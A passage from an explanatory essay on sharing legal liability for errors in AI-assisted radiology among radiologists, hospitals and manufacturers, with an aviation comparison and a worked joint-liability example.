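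Sharing liability fits the causes of error better. The radiologist would be liable for missing a bleed she should have seen, the hospital for failing to test the software or act on complaints, and the manufacturer for a defect or a misleading accuracy claim. AJMC compares this with aviation, where pilots, systems and manufacturers share the fault when automation fails. The comparison has limits because crash investigators usually have detailed recordings. Hospitals would need to keep comparable records of which version of the AI ran, what it displayed, and what the radiologist concluded before and after seeing it.

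The main objection to sharing liability is that it can turn a lawsuit into a three-way dispute while the patient waits. Thieme and colleagues note that questions of accountability for AI-assisted decisions involve insurers as well as individual users and hospitals, which adds another party. Joint liability reduces the problem for the patient. Suppose a court awards €1 million and finds the manufacturer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. If they are jointly liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the hospital bears the manufacturer's €600,000 share and the patient is still fully compensated. Many US states have restricted joint liability, so the patient could bear that loss there instead.
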